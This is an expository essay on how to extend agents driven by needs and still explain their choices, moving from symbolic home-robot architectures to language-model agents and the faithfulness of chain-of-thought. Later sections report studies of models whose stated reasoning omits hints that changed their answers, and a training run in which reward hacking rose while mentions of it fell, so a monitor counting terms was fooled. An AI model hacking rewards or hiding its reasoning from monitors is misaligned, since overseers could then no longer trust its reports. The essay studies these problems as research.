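The essay summarises experiments by Sridharan and his collaborators, so it is partly an argument for their own approach. The method also relies on the robot finding out that it has failed. This is obvious when a stack collapses, but there was no such sign with the jigsaw, so the robot would have learned something only if the person complained.

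### A toolbox of decision strategies

Developers can also make the method of choosing replaceable. Olson divides a decision into finding the options, assessing them by *cues* such as distance, combining the assessments, ranking the options, and deciding whether the best is good enough. If it isn't, the robot repeats the process with new options or cues. Each step is a separate module, and a theorem prover (a program that searches for logical proofs) assembles compatible modules into a behaviour tree.

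This could make the home robot much safer to extend. The robot could compare options by one need at a time, from the most important to the least, and look at the next need only to break a tie. If relaxation came last, it could never reverse a decision that energy or contact had settled, so the developer could add it without adjusting any weights. The disadvantage is that the robot would give up a great benefit to a lower need for a tiny benefit to a higher one.

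With both strategies available, the robot could use sums on ordinary evenings and strict priorities when its battery is nearly empty. But then it needs a method for choosing between strategies, and perhaps a way to choose that method. Olson stops this regress with a simple rule that makes good enough guesses. The thesis demonstrates three strategies on a simulated domestic robot searching an apartment for a book. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but doesn't measure whether they are easier to extend than an ordinary program.

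### When an extension breaks the explanations

After the update, the person asks the home robot why it is driving to its charger, then asks for more detail. The Bielefeld template names the need that the chosen strategy affects most. Charging lowers the need for energy by 0.5 and the need for relaxation by 0.4, so the robot answers that its need for energy was medium. Setting each need to zero in turn shows what the answer leaves out (again, no need can fall below zero):

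| | Charge | Approach the user | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needs as described | 0.6075 | 0.7875 | Charge |
| Energy at zero | 0.585 | 0.3675 | Approach |
| Contact at zero | 0.0475 | 0.725 | Charge |
| Relaxation at zero | 0.585 | 0.4875 | Approach |

The need for energy contributed to the decision, but it was just as high on evenings before the update, when the robot came over. The person wants to know what has changed, which is the need for relaxation, and the template doesn't include it.

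The developer may also add a strategy that mainly serves relaxation but forget to name the new need in the templates, in which case the robot will give an incomplete sentence or no answer. It is worse if the decision snapshot still stores only the two old needs. The robot then has no record of a cause of its decision, even though any explanation based on the snapshot may sound normal.

Four tests would catch most of these problems:

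1. **Generate every explanation.** A program goes through all needs, strategies and actions and checks that each has a phrase. With eight needs and six strategies, this takes almost no time.
2. **Replay new decisions from the trace.** If the snapshot contains only energy at 0.6 and contact at 0.7, the replay selects "approach the user", although the robot charged. The mismatch shows that a cause is missing from the trace.
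3. **Remove each stated cause, and each unstated one.** This reveals that relaxation affected the choice even though the explanation omitted it.
4. **Match movements to decisions.** Any motor command without a recorded decision behind it points to a component that bypasses the trace. This would have exposed the command that made the Bielefeld robot drive away from people.

The developer should also run the updated robot on situations stored before the update and list every choice that has changed. Some changes will be intended, and the developer can fix the others or warn the person about them. This comparison requires the trace to record which version of the rules, weights and components made each decision. Recording the version also helps the robot answer questions such as "Why didn't you come over, like last week?" The foil here is the robot's own earlier behaviour, so the best answer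 mentions the update.

### When extension and explanation conflict

Much of what makes an agent easy to extend also makes it easier to explain. TacAir-Soar's developers linked its rules to documentation, military doctrine and interviews with experts, and let users inspect its decisions while it ran. A developer could use those links to find out why a rule existed before changing it, and an expert could use them to check the agent's behaviour. Extending T-ARTUE depends even more directly on explanation, because an expert can correct the weight it gives a helicopter's position only if it shows which facts influenced its choice.

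Sharing parts makes an architecture easier to improve but can make its behavior harder to explain. The pet robot uses the same movement step for eating and playing, so an improvement to that step helps with both. But a log entry that records only the movement step doesn't show whether the robot was hungry or bored, so the developer also has to record which need started it. Developers also have to keep stored reasons up to date, as with the hand-written explanations of simulated soldiers.

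Formulas that add up needs create a more serious conflict. A developer can add a need as one more term without changing the others, but the new term can influence every decision. With eight needs, a complete explanation may have to mention several of them and how much each one counted. Strict priorities usually give a shorter explanation, but they remove the compromises that made the robot's behaviour sensible.

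The conflict is sharpest for components that only have to output a number. Suppose a developer trains a neural network to predict how welcome the robot would be and adds its output to the score for each strategy. This is simple to do, and the developer can replace the network later without changing anything else. But the network is another learned component whose output comes without reasons. Requiring a reason for each prediction would make the network much harder to add, and the developer would then have to check that the reason reflected how the network actually produced the prediction.

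## What changes when a language model does the deciding?

To add a need for relaxation to the home robot, the developer had to choose a starting level, a growth rate, a weight and an effect for every strategy, and the new need still disrupted old decisions. If a large language model made the decisions, the developer could type "You also need some quiet time on your charger" and let the model work out the rest. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, and a language-model agent uses such a model to make some or all of its decisions. These agents are much easier to extend than the architectures described so far. They can also produce a fluent reason for anything they do, whether or not that reason influenced the choice.

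### Where the model sits

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the *prompt*, the text it receives, must contain all the relevant information about the robot's evening. Much of a language-model agent is therefore ordinary program code that assembles the prompt and acts on the model's output.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gave an early general description of this code. The description, called CoALA, borrows much from Soar, including a working memory and separate long-term memories for facts and past episodes. Procedural memory, the agent's know-how, is partly in the program code and partly in the model's weights. External actions include moving and speaking, while internal actions retrieve memories, use the model to reason, or store something new. In each cycle the agent can propose several actions and evaluate them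 before it selects one.

Here is how the home robot might decide to ask for help with charging:

1. A vision model turns the camera image into text: the person is in the armchair and has closed their book.
2. The program retrieves two memories. The charger is behind the sofa, and on Tuesday the person plugged the robot in when it asked.
3. The program fills in a template with the observation, the memories, the instruction about the living room and the robot's needs, which it writes as "slightly tired" and "very lonely".
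4. The language model proposes driving to the charger, starting a chat, or asking the person to plug it in.
5. In a second call, the model predicts how each action would affect each need and rates the three.
6. The program picks the action with the highest rating, which is asking, and converts it into a command.
7. The robot drives to the armchair, and the program stores the episode.

A developer can log every input and output here and read the code for steps 3, 6 and 7, but the language model produces the proposals and ratings internally. Sumers and colleagues compare such a model to a system of if-then rules. A rule rewrites a text $X$ as $X$ followed by $Y$, while a language model gives every possible continuation $Y_i$ a probability $P(Y_i \mid X)$, and the program draws one. A programmer can read the Soar rule that rejected conversation while the person was reading, but whatever made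 the language model favour asking is spread over billions of parameters.

Many agents also skip the evaluation. Of the five agents Sumers and colleagues compare in a table, three only propose actions, and only one, Tree of Thoughts, proposes, evaluates and selects. If the home robot proposed a single action and carried it out, its trace would contain no rejected options. If the person then asked why it didn't use the charger, the model would have to write a comparison it may never have made.

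### A new need in one sentence

When choosing an action, a language model can estimate how each option would affect a new need. A new skill is nearly as easy to add as a new need, because the developer can describe "open the curtains" in a line of the prompt, although somebody still has to supply the program that moves the arm. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes its own skills as code and retrieves them later. Sumers and colleagues consider this kind of learning much riskier than storing facts or episodes, because new code can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

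The model can also fill gaps in the instructions. Under the developer's rule about things on the floor, the jigsaw went back in its box. A language model has learned from a lot of text about households, and would probably infer that it should leave a half-finished jigsaw where it is and not talk to someone who is on the phone. This is a large practical advantage. Sumers and colleagues cite the need for many hand-written rules as one reason cognitive architectures lost popularity in AI.

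However, a gap no longer stops the agent the way a missing rule can stop Soar. A language model can continue any prompt, and the experiments with shortened bug reports showed that it often fails to ask when it should. It also guesses what people in general want, so if this particular person wants jigsaws boxed up by bedtime, the robot will get it wrong, and its trace may not show that it was guessing. In *ADEPTS*, a list of capabilities that agents should have, D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) want an agent to check with the user whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome. They also want it to reveal its reasoning, but admit that a better-performing architecture may be more of a black box.

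The problem of weighing needs also remains. The sentence about quiet time is now in every prompt, so it can influence every decision. The developer could use the Bielefeld formula to calculate how much stronger the need for contact had to be before the robot would come over, but with a language model they have to replay old evenings many times and count how many decisions change.

### Telling a model that it is hungry

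Researchers have mostly given language models needs in order to simulate people. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) builds on Generative Agents, a simulated town whose inhabitants plan their days with a language model. It adds emotions, closeness between characters, and five needs: fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy. Each need has a score from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully satisfied. When a score falls to 3 or below, the program describes it in words. A fullness score of 3 becomes "slightly hungry", 2 "hungry", 1 "very hungry" and 0 "extremely hungry". The program gives the model this description along with the character's plan, and the model decides whether to change the plan. After each activity, the model judges which needs the activity satisfied, and the program raises those scores by one.

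The threshold simplifies some explanations. If the home robot worked this way and its energy score was 4, the prompt for changing its plan wouldn't mention energy, so the robot couldn't truthfully say it changed its plan because this score was low. But the threshold would also make the robot treat a score of 4 like a full battery.

Wang, Chiu and Chiu tested the system in two ways. They had three people label which needs each of 144 activities satisfied, and compared the majority view with the model's labels. They also started characters with one need at zero and measured how much more of the day the characters spent on that need.

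| Need | Agreement with people (1 is perfect) | Change in time spent on the need |
|---|---|---|
| Fullness | 0.97 | +35% |
| Energy | 0.86 | +56% |
| Social contact | 0.74 | +12% |
| Health | 0.69 | +156% |
| Fun | 0.66 | −9% |

The characters responded sensibly to illness, tiredness and hunger, but bored characters spent slightly less time on fun. Wang, Chiu and Chiu point out that characters already spent 11 of their 18 waking hours on things they enjoyed, so their boredom soon passed. The 11 hours may be an overestimate, because in the labelling test the model counted 44% of activities as fun, compared with 10% for the human labellers. It also counted 34% as good for the character's health, compared with 5% for the humans, partly because it treated handling other people's medicine as good for a pharmacist's own health.

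Errors like this affect the robot's explanations as well as its behaviour. If the home robot's model counts tidying near the person as company, the score for social contact rises and the robot stays away. The explanation "I didn't come over because I had enough company" would then be faithful to how the robot decided, but based on a false belief about its own need.

Individual results also varied a lot around the averages. One of the eight characters spent 45% less time eating on the day she started extremely hungry. Each result comes from a single simulated day, so chance may account for much of the variation. The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old, and current models would probably label activities better.

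*Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes D2A, an agent that has no assigned task and derives its tasks from 11 desires. At each step, it proposes three activities, imagines how each would affect its desires, and picks one. Its trace therefore includes the options it rejected, which many agents' traces lack. But the imagined effects are also generated text, so they don't prove that a particular desire caused a particular choice.

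Adding several such mechanisms at once is a better test of extensibility. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) starts from a version of Generative Agents and adds modules for emotion, a sense of self and wandering thoughts, among others. Three evaluators scored the behaviour of eight agents from 0 to 5. The module for the self raised the score for consistency of character from 3.46 to 4.83, and wandering thoughts raised the score for variety of behaviour from 2.73 to 3.93. The full system scored 4.83 and 3.89, so the modules kept nearly all their individual gains when they ran together. This is encouraging because needs added to the Bielefeld formula easily interfere with one another. But average scores for believable behaviour could stay high even if a new module changed many individual decisions.

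Other projects have moved to larger settings. *Towards Human-like Virtual Beings* puts an agent guided by human-like values into simulated 3D households. *E2SIM* (2026) lets agents revise their goals, plans and knowledge over 60 simulated days. These agents repeated themselves less often than the four prompting-only agents they were compared with, but the result comes from a single run, and a model did some of the judging.

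### COGENT and its declared interfaces

A developer can tell a model to act frustrated and get text about frustration, with nothing to connect that text to what the agent does next. Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, designed an architecture to supply the connection. COGENT simulates a person using a desktop computer, so that designers can study how different people might use an interface. It has five modules:

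- Observation takes a screenshot.
- Cognition determines what the simulated user notices, remembers and understands.
- Control judges progress, updates states such as frustration, and decides whether to continue, rest, ask for help or give up.
- Action Reasoning proposes actions and picks one.
- Execution finds the chosen target on the screen and moves the mouse or presses the keys.

Each module has a declared interface, a fixed list of what it may read and what it must return. For example, Action Reasoning can only choose to click on something the simulated user has noticed. Execution receives the whole screenshot but uses it only to locate a target another module has already chosen. These limits let a researcher edit one record and follow the effects from module to module.

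Chi and colleagues demonstrate this with six pairs of runs. In one pair, a report is unavailable at first. The agent tries again and opens it when its initial frustration is low, but decides to ask for help after one try when it is high. A need-like state therefore appears to change behaviour through a mechanism that a developer can inspect. But each condition has only one recorded run, and the researchers selected the pairs during development. Since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, many more runs are needed to measure how much frustration matters.

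The larger tests compare COGENT with recordings of people. All the agents used the same model, GPT-5.4. On 1,208 decisions from 100 tasks, COGENT predicted the person's exact next action 59.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for a single model told to imitate a user. On 43 other tasks, which the agents carried out themselves, COGENT's sequences of actions were also closer to human ones (a distance of 0.511 versus 0.612).

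COGENT makes several model calls for each action, so Chi and colleagues added a baseline to the second test that makes five proposals and takes a vote. That baseline's distance was 0.532, not significantly different from COGENT's, so extra computing may explain much of COGENT's advantage in sequences. COGENT still matched the overall mix of human actions better. The first test had no such baseline. After adjusting for how much people differ from one another, COGENT was about twice as far from people as people were from each other, and no better than the baselines.

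The results for internal states are the most relevant to an agent with needs. Chi and colleagues compared seven states in COGENT, including effort, frustration and sleepiness, with reports from 42 people. COGENT largely reproduced which states rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But they also tested two links between a state and behaviour, and neither was significant in the agent. People under more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, while COGENT showed a slight tendency to switch more.

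One plausible reason is that a language model has learned from text that effort and frustration go together, and can report them consistently even if they have little effect on what it does. Chi and colleagues likewise suggest that the shared meanings of the words may contribute to the correlations. So a believable record of the home robot's rising loneliness is poor evidence that loneliness made it go to the armchair.

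### A reason is more generated text

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input as it continues writing. But the answer can also depend on parts of the prompt that don't appear in the reasoning, so the text may be an incomplete decision trace.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer by editing the reasoning or planting a hint. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. If a model reaches the same answer despite a serious error in the reasoning, the reasoning may not have produced it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that models could pick an answer because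 of a superficial cue in the prompt and then justify it on other grounds.

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B only when the hint is present, the hint changed the answer, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, applied this test to models trained to reason at length and found that their reasoning did not always mention the hint.

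Training a model to reason at length seems to make its stated reasoning more faithful. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without such training, but the test used only one kind of hint, the user's own opinion, on one set of exam-style questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. For example, a robot might answer yes both when asked whether the armchair is nearer than the charger and when asked whether the charger is nearer than the armchair. Reasoning models did better here too, but they were not entirely faithful.

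*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the reasoning and the final answer can diverge in models with public weights. A cause may appear in the reasoning but not in the answer, so a decision trace should store both. These experiments mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The home robot's needs are in its prompt, so a developer can test them the same way as hints. Suppose the robot comes to the armchair in 80 of 100 runs when the prompt includes "very lonely", and in 30 of 100 when it doesn't. If loneliness never stops the robot from coming, it caused about 50 of the 80 visits. If the robot mentions loneliness in its reasons for only 20 visits, then at least about 30 visits were caused by loneliness but explained without it.

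### Training what the model writes

A developer who dislikes a robot's stated reasons might train it to give better ones. The robot could then learn to state different reasons without changing its behaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It examines *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a shortcut the developers didn't want, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

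If the number of hacks had risen in line with those signs, from 100 to 126, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that only counted hacking terms would have recorded a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, the model still discussed hacking roughly as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, though the figures come from one small run. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning. A developer can infer less from what a model leaves out when the model has more of this control.

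In the Bielefeld studies, people did not find the robot's own needs an adequate justification for its behaviour. If a manufacturer trained such a robot on users' ratings of its explanations, there is a realistic danger that it would stop saying "I was lonely" but keep interrupting people for company.

### Modules, symbols or the model's internal activity

Developers have three main ways to get better evidence than the model's own account.

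| Approach | What it makes visible | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit modules around the model | What each module received and returned, and what happens when someone edits it | How the model got from one to the other, and which general knowledge it used |
| A symbolic decision-maker that uses the model only for language or perception | The options, numbers and rules behind the choice | Why the model described the scene as it did |
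| Inspection of the model's internal activity | Information the model holds but doesn't write down | Anything nobody has looked for, and often whether the model used what they found |

COGENT takes the first approach, and one of its runs shows why module records need checking. An agent with an empty memory had to find a file manager among unfamiliar icons. On its fourth attempt, the description of its chosen action named the correct icon, a smiling face, but the agent clicked the browser. An explanation based on the description would have been false. Chi and colleagues caught the mismatch because they also recorded the click.

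They also changed five parts of COGENT and repeated all 1,208 predictions five times. Three of the changes, including access to the full screen and a memory that lasts only one step, made no detectable difference to how well COGENT predicted people, though individual decisions may still have changed. So although a record of what the simulated user noticed looks like a cause of the next action, someone has to edit the record and rerun the agent to find out whether it is.

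General knowledge is harder to isolate, because even with an empty memory the model may recognise an icon from its training. Deleting a fact from the memory therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent no longer knows it. Manzanilla-Granados, Navarrete-Cazales and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Cognitive Allocation*, also divide a model's work into four stages, each of which leaves a record that people can inspect. Their system takes no actions, and they tested it only on questions about agriculture, so it offers little evidence about agents that must decide what to do.

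The second approach keeps the language model out of the final choice. Sumers and colleagues note that researchers have already used language models as a source of knowledge inside symbolic architectures. The home robot could keep the Bielefeld formula and use a language model to assess whether the person looks free to talk and to phrase the answer. A developer could then replay the choice exactly and set each need to zero, but still couldn't see why the model classified the person as free. The developer would also have to check the wording, since a model that rephrases "my need for contact was higher than my need for energy" might change the stated reason to "I thought you'd like some company."

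This approach is harder to extend, but a language model could make it easier. When a developer adds a need for relaxation, the model could propose its effect for each of the six strategies, and the developer could correct the six numbers and store them with a note of where they came from. The correction matters because a model can make unsupported assumptions, such as the pharmacist's good health. The robot would still have to choose from a fixed list of strategies, whereas a language model choosing its actions might have it ask a visitor to plug it in.

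The third approach is to examine the network's internal activity. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to detect a piece of information in that activity. For the home robot, the researcher could record the activity on several hundred evenings, half of them with "very lonely" in the prompt, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. They could then apply the probe on an evening when the robot's written reason mentions only the battery.

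A positive probe result wouldn't prove much by itself, because the words were in the prompt and some trace of them is bound to be in the network. To test whether the pattern that the probe detects affects the choice, the researcher would have to suppress it and run the choice again. If the robot then stayed away, the pattern probably affected the choice, but it might also represent the *person's* loneliness, which would be a very different reason for coming over.

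Probing requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent out their models usually don't provide. If the program writes a need into the prompt, deleting those words takes less effort and gives a result that is easier to interpret. Probes are more useful when the suspected cause is something nobody wrote down, such as the model's prediction that the person wouldn't mind an interruption.
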